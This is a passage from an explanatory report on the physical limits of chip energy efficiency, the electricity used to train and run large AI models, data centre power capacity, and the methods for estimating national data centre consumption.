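An operation also involves many switches. Ho's team counted 368 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers, and assumed that a well-integrated design could use 300. If a tenth of them switch during a multiplication, the 30 switches use 7.5 aJ at 0.25 aJ each, not counting the wires.

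Lowering the supply voltage would save energy in both the switches and the wires, but only down to a point. A logic gate must put out a signal at least as clean as the one it receives, or errors grow from gate to gate. For this the gate needs a sufficient difference between its "on" and "off" currents, which sets a minimum voltage:

*V*<sub>min</sub> = 2(*kT*/*q*) · ln(1 + *S* / (2.3 *kT*/*q*))

Here *kT*/*q* is the thermal voltage of 26 mV, and *S* is the gate voltage that changes the leakage current tenfold, at best 60 mV. The result is 36 mV at room temperature. (Ho and colleagues print the formula without its logarithm, which would give 104 mV, but their figure of 36 mV is correct.)

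At 36 mV the "on" current is only about four times the "off" current, so large circuits would hardly work. They would also waste energy, because a lower voltage slows a circuit and it then leaks for longer during each operation. Ho's team cites Zhai and colleagues, who found that a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy per operation at around 0.2 V. The team also cites another estimate of 0.5 V, which allows 0.2 V to hold leakage down and 0.3 V to drive enough current. Compared with a typical 0.7 V, switching at 0.2 V would take a twelfth of the energy, and switching at 0.5 V about half.

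### An estimate of the ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues combined these obstacles into an estimate of the most FLOP per joule that ordinary digital chips can reach. In their model, the energy of one FP4 operation has two parts:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × *V*²)

They could not pin down any of these quantities, so they gave each one a range.

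| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 aJ | 1 aJ | earlier studies of reliable switching |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | the 4-bit multiplier; control circuits |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 | at least one wire per switch |
| Capacitance of wire | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm | a tenth of today's value; today's value |
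| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | five times the spacing of transistor gates |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | low-voltage studies; industry roadmap for 2037 |

The wire lengths in the table are based on the H100, whose power and clock speed imply about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. That is five times the 48-nanometre spacing between the gates of the smallest current transistors, and this ratio is assumed to stay the same as transistors shrink. The longest wires correspond to a gate spacing of 38 nanometres, which the industry roadmap expects in 2037. The shortest correspond to transistors 2.5 nanometres wide, or about five repeating units of the silicon crystal.

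They left out leakage. By their estimate, the best current transistors could limit it to about 0.01 W across an H100-sized chip. That is optimistic, since fast circuits work best when leakage is about 30% of dynamic power, but a 30% correction is small compared with the ranges in the table.

The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each run drew each quantity from its range, with every tenfold interval equally likely, and calculated the FLOP per joule. Because some inputs may depend on each other, the simulation also correlated them with random strength and direction, which widened the spread of results.

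The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Putting the midpoint of every range into the formula gives about twice as much, 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The simulation came out lower because in most runs one of the two parts was much larger than the other, and the larger part dominates the sum. (The printed range for the wires alone is 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per joule, but the inputs in the table give 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>.)

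The team divided the ceiling by 16 to compare it with the H100, using the quadratic rule for the energy of multiplication. This gives 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. A chip at the ceiling could match the H100's speed while using 3.4 W.

### When chips would reach it

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, the rate for ordinary computers after 2000, that would take 21 years. Counting from the H100's launch in 2022, the date would be about 2043. The factor-of-five uncertainty in the estimate moves this by about six years either way, from 2037 to 2049. If efficiency instead doubled every 1.9 years, as measured for data-centre GPUs between 2016 and 2024, the date would be around 2037.

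Newer chips allow a fresh comparison, and the answer depends on the number format. The table uses the specifications of Nvidia's B200 and Rubin.

| Chip | Efficiency at TDP | Ceiling | Gain left | Date at 2.7 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022), FP16 | 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 207× | 2043 |
| B200 (2024), FP16 | 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 130× | 2043 |
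| B200 (2024), FP4 | 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 520× | 2048 |
| Rubin (2026), FP4 | 15–19 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 240–310× | 2047–2048 |

The remaining gain differs by a factor of four between the two B200 rows, although they describe the same chip, because the B200 does only 4 times as many FP4 as FP16 operations per joule, while the quadratic rule predicts 16 times as many. The FP4 rows are the fairer comparison because the ceiling comes from a count of the switches in a 4-bit circuit, so they need no conversion. They imply a remaining gain slightly above the headline figure of 200, and a limit in the late 2040s.

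### How far to trust the estimate

The model's biggest omission is memory. It includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuit, so its result is a ceiling on the efficiency of arithmetic, not of a whole processor. At 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule, one operation uses about 0.2 fJ. Today's wires take about 100 fJ to move a bit one millimetre, so the same energy would move a 4-bit number half a micrometre. Reading the number from external memory at 5 pJ per bit takes 20,000 fJ, as much as 94,000 operations at the ceiling.

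To run at full speed, an H100 must do 600 operations for each 16-bit number it fetches from memory. If a future chip did the same with 4-bit numbers and its memory still used 5 pJ per bit, memory alone would limit it to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, however efficient its transistors. That is only 1.5 to 2 times Rubin's efficiency on paper. Designers can reuse each number more often and shorten the path to memory, so this is not a prediction. But it means that most of the 200-fold gain depends on memory improvements that the model does not cover, and the efficiency of practical chips could stop improving long before the 2040s.

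The lower end of the range for switching energy is also doubtful. By Frank's formula, a switch using 0.03 aJ, or about 7*kT*, would fail about once in 1,400 times. If the lowest value were 0.25 aJ, the level at which an H100 would make one error a year, the ceiling would roughly halve. Neural networks can tolerate some errors in their arithmetic, though probably not in the control circuits. Allowing for operation at 0.1 V is also generous, because energy use was lowest at about 0.2 V in the studies the team cites.

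The narrow definition of CMOS may instead understate how far efficiency can go, because it excludes reversible circuits, which could in principle go below the switching energies in the table. Excluding digital chips that compute inside the memory matters less, because they mainly save the energy of moving data, which the model already leaves out. If they switch ordinary transistors, their arithmetic still faces the same ceiling. That ceiling would not apply to analogue designs, which represent numbers by continuous voltages or currents.

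The 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> figure is therefore best read as an optimistic bound for conventional chips. Ho's team interpreted it as a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving after another 207-fold gain. Omitting memory and using generous lower ranges both raise the figure, so it seems more likely than not that efficiency will stop improving sooner, unless chipmakers abandon the conventional approach.

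### Other estimates and earlier forecasts

Frank had made a similar estimate in 2005. A signal at that time consisted of about 10,000 electrons with around one electronvolt each, or about 1 fJ in total. At some 100,000 logic operations per 64-bit calculation (FP64), an ideal chip could do 10<sup>10</sup> FP64 operations per joule. Ordinary transistors could not work with much fewer than 100 electrons, which allowed a 100-fold gain, and a switch that used a single electron could gain another 100-fold. With the quadratic rule, these levels convert to FP4 as follows:

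| Estimate | FP4 operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Frank, ordinary transistors with 100 electrons | 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues, lower end (one standard deviation) | 0.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues, geometric mean | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues, upper end | 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Frank, one electron per bit | 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The two studies used different methods, and Ho's central figure falls between Frank's two levels. However, the factor of 256 in the conversion makes the agreement look closer than it is.

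Frank's dates did not hold up. He expected the historical pace to use up the potential of ordinary transistors by 2015 and of single electrons by 2025. By the quadratic rule, the B200 of 2024 does only about 14 times as much per joule as his ideal 2005 chip. In his slides *The Future of Computing* (2005), he estimated that the Landauer limit itself was 15 to 30 years away. In *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (2005), Vitányi extrapolated that the energy of a logic operation would have to fall below *kT* within 20 years, but the 10 aJ of the 2020 processors is still about 2,400*kT*. The forecasters assumed that efficiency would keep doubling at the old rate, but it slowed, so reaching the limit will take longer.

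Demaine and colleagues calculated in 2016 that chips would reach the Landauer limit in under 18 years if every transistor erased a bit in each computation, and in 59 years if each computation erased only a 64-bit result. Recalculating from their inputs gives about 8 and 49 years instead. An estimated date means little until it is settled how many bits an operation must erase.

Industry roadmaps suggest slower progress than any of these trends. According to Ho's team, the 2022 edition of the main international roadmap projects that by 2037 gate spacing will fall from 48 to 38 nanometres and voltage from 0.7 to 0.6 V, while the capacitance of wires per unit length stays the same. These changes would cut the energy needed to charge a wire by a factor of only 1.7. Doubling efficiency every 2.7 years over the same 15 years would require a 47-fold improvement. Nearly all of that would have to come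 from better designs, shorter number formats or ways of using more silicon at lower voltage.

According to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022), Jonathan Koomey regards people's cleverness, not physics, as the only limit on his trend. Zhang disagrees. He calculates that the original trend would reach the Landauer limit around 2050, and proposes a formula in which each year's gain shrinks, which delays that point. Both positions can be partly right. Physics limits how little energy a CMOS chip can use for a 4-bit multiplication, but it sets no similar limit on how few multiplications a task needs, and programmers often find ways to use fewer.

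The 2020 plan aims to improve efficiency more than a millionfold. Even chips that erased bits at the Landauer limit would provide only a factor of 3,500, and the remaining factor of about 290 would have to come from changing fewer bits per instruction. The planners therefore draw attention to the number of bit changes per instruction, which they call bit utilisation efficiency, though they also write that nobody clearly understands why it has followed its present trend.

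## The power needed to train and run large neural networks

The ceiling on FLOP per joule applies to single operations, but the electricity an AI model uses also depends on how many operations it needs. That number has grown much faster than chips have improved. Companies use this computing for training, which takes weeks or months and happens once for each model, and for inference, which is running the finished model each time someone sends a request.

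### The energy of one training run

The energy of a training run is

energy = operations ÷ (FLOP per joule × utilisation) × server overhead × PUE

FLOP per joule here is the accelerator's efficiency at its thermal design power. Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its accelerators. It is above 1 because ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans also draw power.

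Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published most of the figures needed for the calculation. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Running it takes two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. At six operations per parameter for each token, the total is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is also the figure Notebookcheck reports. In a benchmark of the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 per parameter for each token. This count is probably higher because it includes some arithmetic that involves no parameters. Using it would raise the training total to 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

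| Step | Factor | Energy so far |
|---|---|---|
| All operations at the H100's peak FP16 efficiency | 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule | 7.5 GWh |
| Utilisation of 40% | ÷ 0.4 | 19 GWh |
| Rest of the server | × 1.82 | 34 GWh |
| PUE of 1.2 | × 1.2 | 41 GWh |

The utilisation comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes Meta's training on up to 16,000 H100s that ran at 38% to 43% of their maximum speed. The other two factors come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI. A server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per 700 W chip. Cooling and power conversion add another 10% to 30% in large AI data centres.

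Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, compared with the 26.7 million that the calculation predicts at 40% utilisation. The extra hours probably went on hardware failures, restarts and further training after the main run. If all the disclosed hours are counted, utilisation was 35%, within the 30–40% that EPRI considers typical.

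At 700 W each, those hours come to 21.6 GWh for the accelerators alone. People often quote a figure like this as the energy of the whole run, but it leaves a lot out. For the earlier Llama 2, Meta wrote that its calculation ignored network equipment, the rest of the server and cooling, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*. Adding the server and a PUE of 1.2 gives 47 GWh. That is too high if the machines did not draw their rated power throughout, and EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average about 70% of it. The run therefore probably took between 33 and 47 GWh, or four to six times the 7.5 GWh that the chip's specifications suggest. (Notebookcheck gave the 405B model 39.3 million GPU-hours, but that is the total for three models of different sizes.)

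Of these inputs, the number of operations varies the most. According to EPRI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used around a tenth of the computing that went into Llama 3.1 405B to train a model that matches or beats it on standard tests. DeepSeek's cluster needed about 3 MW, compared with about 24 MW for the 16,000 chips Meta used to train Llama. Chips that improve by 40% a year take almost seven years to deliver a tenfold saving.

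### An overestimate and its correction

Errors in these inputs multiply, so the result can be far off, as it was in the best-known estimate of training energy. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated the energy used to train several language models. One of the estimates was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best. Google had run the search and published the number of training steps but not the energy used.

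Strubell's team converted the steps into 274,120 hours on a machine with eight P100 GPUs drawing about 1.5 kW. With a PUE of 1.58, the average for data centres at the time, this came to 656 MWh. Generating that electricity with the average American power mix would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including their fuel. Newspapers widely repeated the car comparison, often as the emissions from training a single AI model. The paper estimated that training one large model of the same type, without the search, took 201 kWh, less than 1/3,000 as much energy.

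In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that the search had used 7.5 MWh and caused 3.2 tonnes of emissions, which made the earlier estimate 88 times too high. Strubell's team had overestimated the number of operations by a factor of nearly 19 because they assumed full-sized models, while the search had tested its designs on a small stand-in task. The remaining factor of about 5 came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre.

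Strubell's team used reasonable averages where Google had not disclosed figures. Outsiders could not have corrected the larger mistake, since the published description of the search was easy to misread. But the correction came from Google, whose own emissions were in question, and it relied on the company's internal data.

Patterson's team also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used 1,287 MWh. The run took 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations on V100 chips running at about 20% of their maximum speed. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 120 times as many operations but about 26 to 37 times as much energy, so energy per operation fell by a factor of three to five in four years.

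### Why the power of training keeps rising

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues published *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Carbon emissions can fall while electricity use rises if the electricity gets cleaner, but there is no sign yet that the power used for the largest models is leveling off.

EPRI found that the power needed for the largest training runs grew 2.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW. Two years later xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100 GPUs in Memphis, at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. If the site had drawn its full capacity for the roughly 120 days of training, it would have used 432 GWh, about ten times the energy used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

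The growth in power is the growth in computation divided by the gains in chip efficiency and in the length of runs. EPRI illustrates this with rounded historical rates, which the table also extends to five years:

| | Change per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest runs | 4× | 1,024× |
| Chip efficiency | 1.4× | 5.4× |
| Length of a run | 1.26× | 3.2× |
| Power needed | 2.3× | 60× |

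Chip efficiency improved by 26% to 40% a year, depending on which chips EPRI included, so it doubled every two to three years. To keep power steady while operations quadrupled each year and training runs lengthened at the old rate, chips would have had to become 3.2 times as efficient every year. That is far faster than efficiency improved even in the fastest period of Koomey's law.

Spreading the same training run over more days reduces the power it needs but not the energy, because a smaller cluster runs for longer. As runs have lengthened, energy per run has grown faster than power, at about 2.9-fold a year at the rates in the table.

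The same split roughly works for GPT-4 and Grok 3. Training Grok 3 took about 20 times as many operations as training GPT-4 and about 7 times the power. Its H100s are 1.8 times as efficient as the A100s that OpenAI reportedly used, and its training run was about a quarter longer. Multiplying the increases in power, efficiency and duration gives 15 or 16. The remaining gap could come from better utilisation or from errors in the estimates, since neither company has published full details.

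Developers keep adding operations because models have improved predictably with more training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The cost has been rising about 2.4-fold a year, according to an estimate that EPRI cites, and the Memphis cluster cost around $7 billion. EPRI expects growth in computation to slow by the 2030s at the latest, mainly because nobody can afford to quadruple it every year indefinitely.

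Up to 2030, however, EPRI expects the power used by the largest runs to grow slightly faster than before, by 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. It assumes that chips become 33% to 52% more efficient each year; the higher rate includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Power grows faster because EPRI expects the length of runs to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. At the old rate, runs would have gone from 100 days to 400 in six years. A run that lasts more than 14 or 15 months is likely to finish behind a rival that starts later on better chips with better methods.

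The forecast treats the three rates as independent, a weakness that EPRI acknowledges. If runs stop getting longer, a developer may settle for less computation rather than build an even larger cluster. Faster progress in chip efficiency may likewise lead to larger models instead of lower power. The upper end of the forecast therefore depends on developers wanting the same growth in computation no matter how hard it is to achieve.

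### The largest AI sites in late 2026

Data on AI data centres are now more up to date than data on models, because companies rarely disclose what they used for a training run, but construction is visible from outside. Epoch AI estimates the data centres' power from satellite images, permits, company statements and the size of the visible cooling equipment. Its figures are for IT power, the power the computing equipment can draw. To estimate the power needed by the whole site, Epoch AI usually multiplies this by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

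The current figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which it updated on 6 November.

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | below the top five |
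| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | below the top three | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | below the top three | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | below the top three | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The table gives capacity; the actual draw is usually lower and can change by half within a second. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

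It has probably changed already. A Chinese news brief of 6 December, 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, the largest data centre in the world. It also reports a post by Musk, whose company owns the site, saying that this capacity would double in about 30 days. Doubling would bring the site to about 2.5 GW, well above Epoch AI's figure for its completed capacity, and Musk's schedules have often slipped.

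Computing capacity has grown faster than power at these sites. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work. The first Colossus site had 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 1,475,000 for its successor in late November 2026, which fits the trend closely. Between the two sites, computing capacity has risen about fifteenfold, while IT power has risen about tenfold from the roughly 128 MW that servers for 100,000 H100s need.

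That is 2.7-fold growth in power a year, near the top of EPRI's forecast range for training runs. A site's power is not exactly comparable with a training run's, because a site can run many jobs at once. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the AI developer Reflection all use Colossus 2 alongside its owner. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of a gigawatt site the largest training run now uses.

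### How to measure the energy of a request

The energy used for inference can be calculated with the same formula as for training, using the operations for one answer instead of a whole run. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, a 500-token answer needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations. An H100 could do these in a tenth of a second at full speed, but inference rarely comes close to full speed because the chip often has to wait for data from memory. At 10% utilisation, the answer takes one second. A chip with its share of the server and cooling can draw 1,500 W, and at 70% of that, one second uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

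That agrees with Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for a typical ChatGPT request. The model's size and the utilisation are both guesses, and doubling either the model's size or the answer's length doubles the result.

Researchers can also measure the power of real hardware while it answers requests, but this does not settle the matter either. In their review of earlier work, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, list figures that span more than a factor of ten:

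| Model | Energy per request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 4 Wh | measured on chips, processors and memory, one request at a time |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 3 Wh | estimated from hardware specifications |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 0.3 Wh | measured on the GPUs only |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 0.3 Wh | estimated, as above |
| ChatGPT average (2025) | 0.34 Wh | stated by OpenAI's chief executive, without a method |

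Two measurements of the energy Llama 3.1 70B uses per request differ by a factor of six, at 0.28 and 1.7 Wh. Batching probably explains most of the difference. The research group that measured 1.7 Wh ran one request at a time to make models easier to compare, while the other grouped requests as a commercial service would.

Reported energy use also depends on which equipment a study counts. GPU power is easy to read from software, so many studies report only that. Others include the server's processors and memory, and very few count cooling or idle machines.

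### Google's figure for a text prompt

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, published the first measurement of a large AI service in normal operation. They recorded the electricity that each machine assigned to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, drew through its power supply. They counted the smaller models that sort and check prompts as well as the main ones. Then they multiplied by PUE and divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer. For the median text prompt in May 2025 the result was 0.24 Wh:

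| Part | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The idle machines cover sudden peaks in traffic and breakdowns. The figure falls to 0.10 Wh if it includes only the accelerators, and only prompts handled in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. This narrower boundary is closer to that of most earlier studies.

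The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, data storage, the user's phone or laptop, and the internet connection between the user and Google. It covers only text prompts, not images or video.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is an unusual kind of median. Elsworth's team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Long or difficult prompts raise a model's average but cannot move the median much, and the team reports that a small share of prompts used a disproportionate amount of energy. The mean, which Google did not publish, is probably higher, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the total.

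Google reported that energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold in the preceding year. That implies the median prompt used nearly 8 Wh in May 2024, more than most outsiders had guessed. Google attributed a factor of 23 to changes in the models and a further factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The model changes included smaller models trained to imitate larger ones and designs that use only part of the model for each token. Because the reported median is one model's average, it can drop steeply when the company moves ordinary prompts to a smaller model. Users who chose the largest model may have seen a much smaller saving.

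Google has an interest in a low figure, and no outsider has checked its data. Still, the figure agrees closely with Epoch AI's estimate and OpenAI's statement, and it counts more sources of energy use than most academic studies do. An estimate of a few tenths of a watt-hour for an ordinary text answer in 2025 is now well supported, and the older value of 3 Wh is out of date.

### Reasoning, video and agents

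The IEA found in April 2026 that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text generation. Independent work from 2025 and 2026 broadly supports this, although the ratios vary widely by task.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it may produce 10,000 tokens where an ordinary model produces 500. Energy use rises at least in proportion. It often rises further because the chip has to store each user's growing text in memory, so it can process fewer requests at once. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips and found that the kind of text task could change energy use 25-fold. In *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), Jegham and colleagues estimated that a long prompt to OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's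 R1, both reasoning models, uses over 33 Wh. They inferred this from response times and assumptions about the hardware, so it is much less certain than a measurement.

In 2025, MIT Technology Review measured the energy use of an open video model with help from academic researchers. A five-second clip took about 3.4 million joules, or 940 Wh, after the journalists doubled the GPU's energy to account for other energy use. That is about as much energy as 3,900 of Google's median text prompts use. An older version of the model used about 109,000 joules for a lower-quality clip. Chung's team found that generating a video sometimes took more than 100 times as much energy as generating a still image.

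Agents are programs in which a model works through a task, such as finding and fixing a software fault, in many steps. Each step is a new request that usually includes the whole history so far. A task of 200 steps would use 48 Wh if every step used as much energy as Google's median prompt, but most steps use more because of their long histories. Companies have published hardly any measurements of agents in ordinary use, even though agents can run for hours.

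Averages don't show this mix. If one request in a thousand takes a thousand times the energy of each of the others, it roughly doubles the total. The IEA calculated that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. At the MIT Technology Review figure, 4 TWh would make about 4.3 billion five-second video clips, or roughly one every two years for each person on Earth.

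Within months, a busy service can use more energy for inference than was used to train its model. Assuming that training Llama 3.1 405B took 40 GWh, it used as much energy as about 170 billion median Gemini prompts. A service handling 2 billion such prompts a day would use that much in about 12 weeks. Inference used 60% of Google's machine-learning energy in the years before 2022, according to a paper by Patterson and colleagues that EPRI cites. A press report put OpenAI's expected computing costs for 2024 at $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research.

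### Does cheaper computing raise total use?

Economists call it a rebound when an efficiency gain makes something cheaper and people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, the rebound exceeds 100%. William Stanley Jevons described this case in 1865 for coal and steam engines, and people often call it the Jevons paradox.

According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the kinds of task had stayed the same, their number would have had to grow at least 15-fold to account for that rise. Major providers reported that active users tripled and revenue rose fivefold in about a year, so most of the growth would have to come from each user requesting more tasks or harder ones.

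But a rise in use after a fall in cost does not prove that the fall caused the rise. The models also became much better, investors paid for capacity ahead of demand, and companies put AI into products whose users had not asked for it. AI-focused data centres also do training, which the cost per query does not measure. Measuring the rebound would require an estimate of how much people would have used AI if it had stayed expensive, and no study cited here has tried to make one. The 50% increase is consistent with a rebound above 100%, but also with demand that would have grown anyway.

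Cheaper electricity is unlikely to be the main way that efficiency increases AI use. Five years of power for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so cheaper energy alone would barely change the price of an answer. Reducing the number of operations lowers the price more because it saves chip time as well as electricity. Google's 23-fold saving from better models was of this kind. A company that needs a twentieth of the chips for simple prompts can offer longer answers, reasoning or video at a price people will pay. Some of the growth in energy use also goes toward better output. In MIT Technology Review's test, the newer video model used about 30 times the energy of the old one to make a better clip.

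The evidence is somewhat stronger for training, because developers openly reinvest what they save. EPRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year over a decade, yet the computing used in the largest runs still grew about fourfold a year. When DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a strong reasoning model could be cheap to train, some investors expected demand for chips to fall. Instead, all the large American cloud companies announced substantial increases in AI spending for the year. They may have already planned these increases, so the timing is weak evidence, but no slowdown followed.

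EPRI also says efficiency could lower total electricity use if models reach a point where more computing no longer improves them much, because better methods would get developers there sooner and with less electricity. EPRI found little evidence of such a plateau by 2025.

Rebound is easiest to predict where power is the scarce input. A site with a 1 GW connection and a queue of customers will use all of that power. If its owner switches to chips that do twice as many operations per joule, the site will do twice as much computation and still draw 1 GW.

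## How much electricity data centres and the whole ICT sector use

All national and world totals for data centre electricity use are estimates, and two careful estimates for the same year can differ by a quarter. Power companies know what each customer uses but rarely publish it, and many servers sit in offices, hospitals and universities whose electricity bills also cover lighting and lifts.

### Ways of counting

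To make a bottom-up estimate, analysts find out how many servers of each kind manufacturers have sold, work out how many are still running, multiply by the power each one draws, and add the energy for cooling and power conversion. This method shows which part of the total is growing, but few of the inputs are public. Market research firms sell the shipment counts and often revise them, and figures for how hard the servers work rest largely on expert opinion. Because analysts multiply the inputs, a 20% error in one of them becomes a 20% error in the estimated energy use of that equipment.

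A top-down estimate starts from totals that companies or utilities report. These usually come from meter readings, so they are accurate for what they cover, but they cover only part of the industry. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total, and analysts had to infer Amazon's part from its water use. A company that rents space in another firm's building may report the same electricity as its landlord, or neither may report it. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, argues that demand from computing in the United States is growing faster than planners and analysts can track it, and calls for more disclosure.

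Utilities also know how much power data centre developers have asked for. The California Energy Commission's *Data Center Methodology Memo* (2026) describes how the commission turns these requests into forecasts of maximum demand and annual consumption. This is difficult because a request gives only a maximum. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that average use is around 50% of connection capacity, but say the evidence for this is poor. Developers may also file the same project with several utilities. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, warns that duplicate and inflated requests can lead planners to overestimate future demand.

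Extrapolation scales up an old estimate using growth in something easier to measure, such as internet traffic or spending. It works only if the energy per gigabyte or per dollar changes in a predictable way. In *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found that data centre traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2018. Scaling up the 194 TWh that data centres used in 2010 by the same factor would give about 2,000 TWh for 2018, but their bottom-up estimate was 205 TWh.

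Spending on chips can also be a misleading guide to electricity use. In the second half of 2025, the market research firm IDC substantially raised its forecasts of revenue from AI chips, while its forecasts of the number of chips were far below earlier ones. Buyers were moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Anyone estimating electricity use from revenue would have had to guess how much of the extra spending went on chips that use more power and how much on higher prices.

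### The Berkeley model step by step

In June 2026, Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, published one of the most detailed bottom-up estimates for any country. Their model covers servers, storage, network equipment, cooling and power conversion, but leaves out cryptocurrency mining.

The model begins with shipments. IDC counts 5.9 million servers and just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024, and expects 10.6 million servers and 19 million accelerators in 2030. About 73% of the 2024 accelerators were GPUs, and the rest were chips that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon had designed for their own use. The model divides the GPUs among servers that hold two, four or eight, and the custom chips among servers assumed to hold five or six. This gives over 1.5 million accelerated servers in 2024 and 4.4 million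 in 2030. Each of the 18 compute trays in a 72-GPU rack counts as one server.

The next step is to work out how many servers are running in a given year, which the modellers call the installed base:

installed this year = installed last year + shipped this year − retired this year

The model assumes that every server retires after a fixed lifetime. For accelerated servers this is five years, so their installed base is the last five years of shipments. Conventional servers last 5.7 years on average, up from 4.4 in 2019. In 2024 the United States had 30.9 million servers in operation, and 4.2 million of them had accelerators. The model projects nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030, including some with no accelerator but extra memory and networking for AI work.

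Each server also needs an average power. Its rated power is the sum of the thermal design power of all its parts, which it rarely reaches. The model therefore uses a lower operational power for a busy server and an idle power for one that is switched on but doing nothing, and combines them:

average power = operational power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

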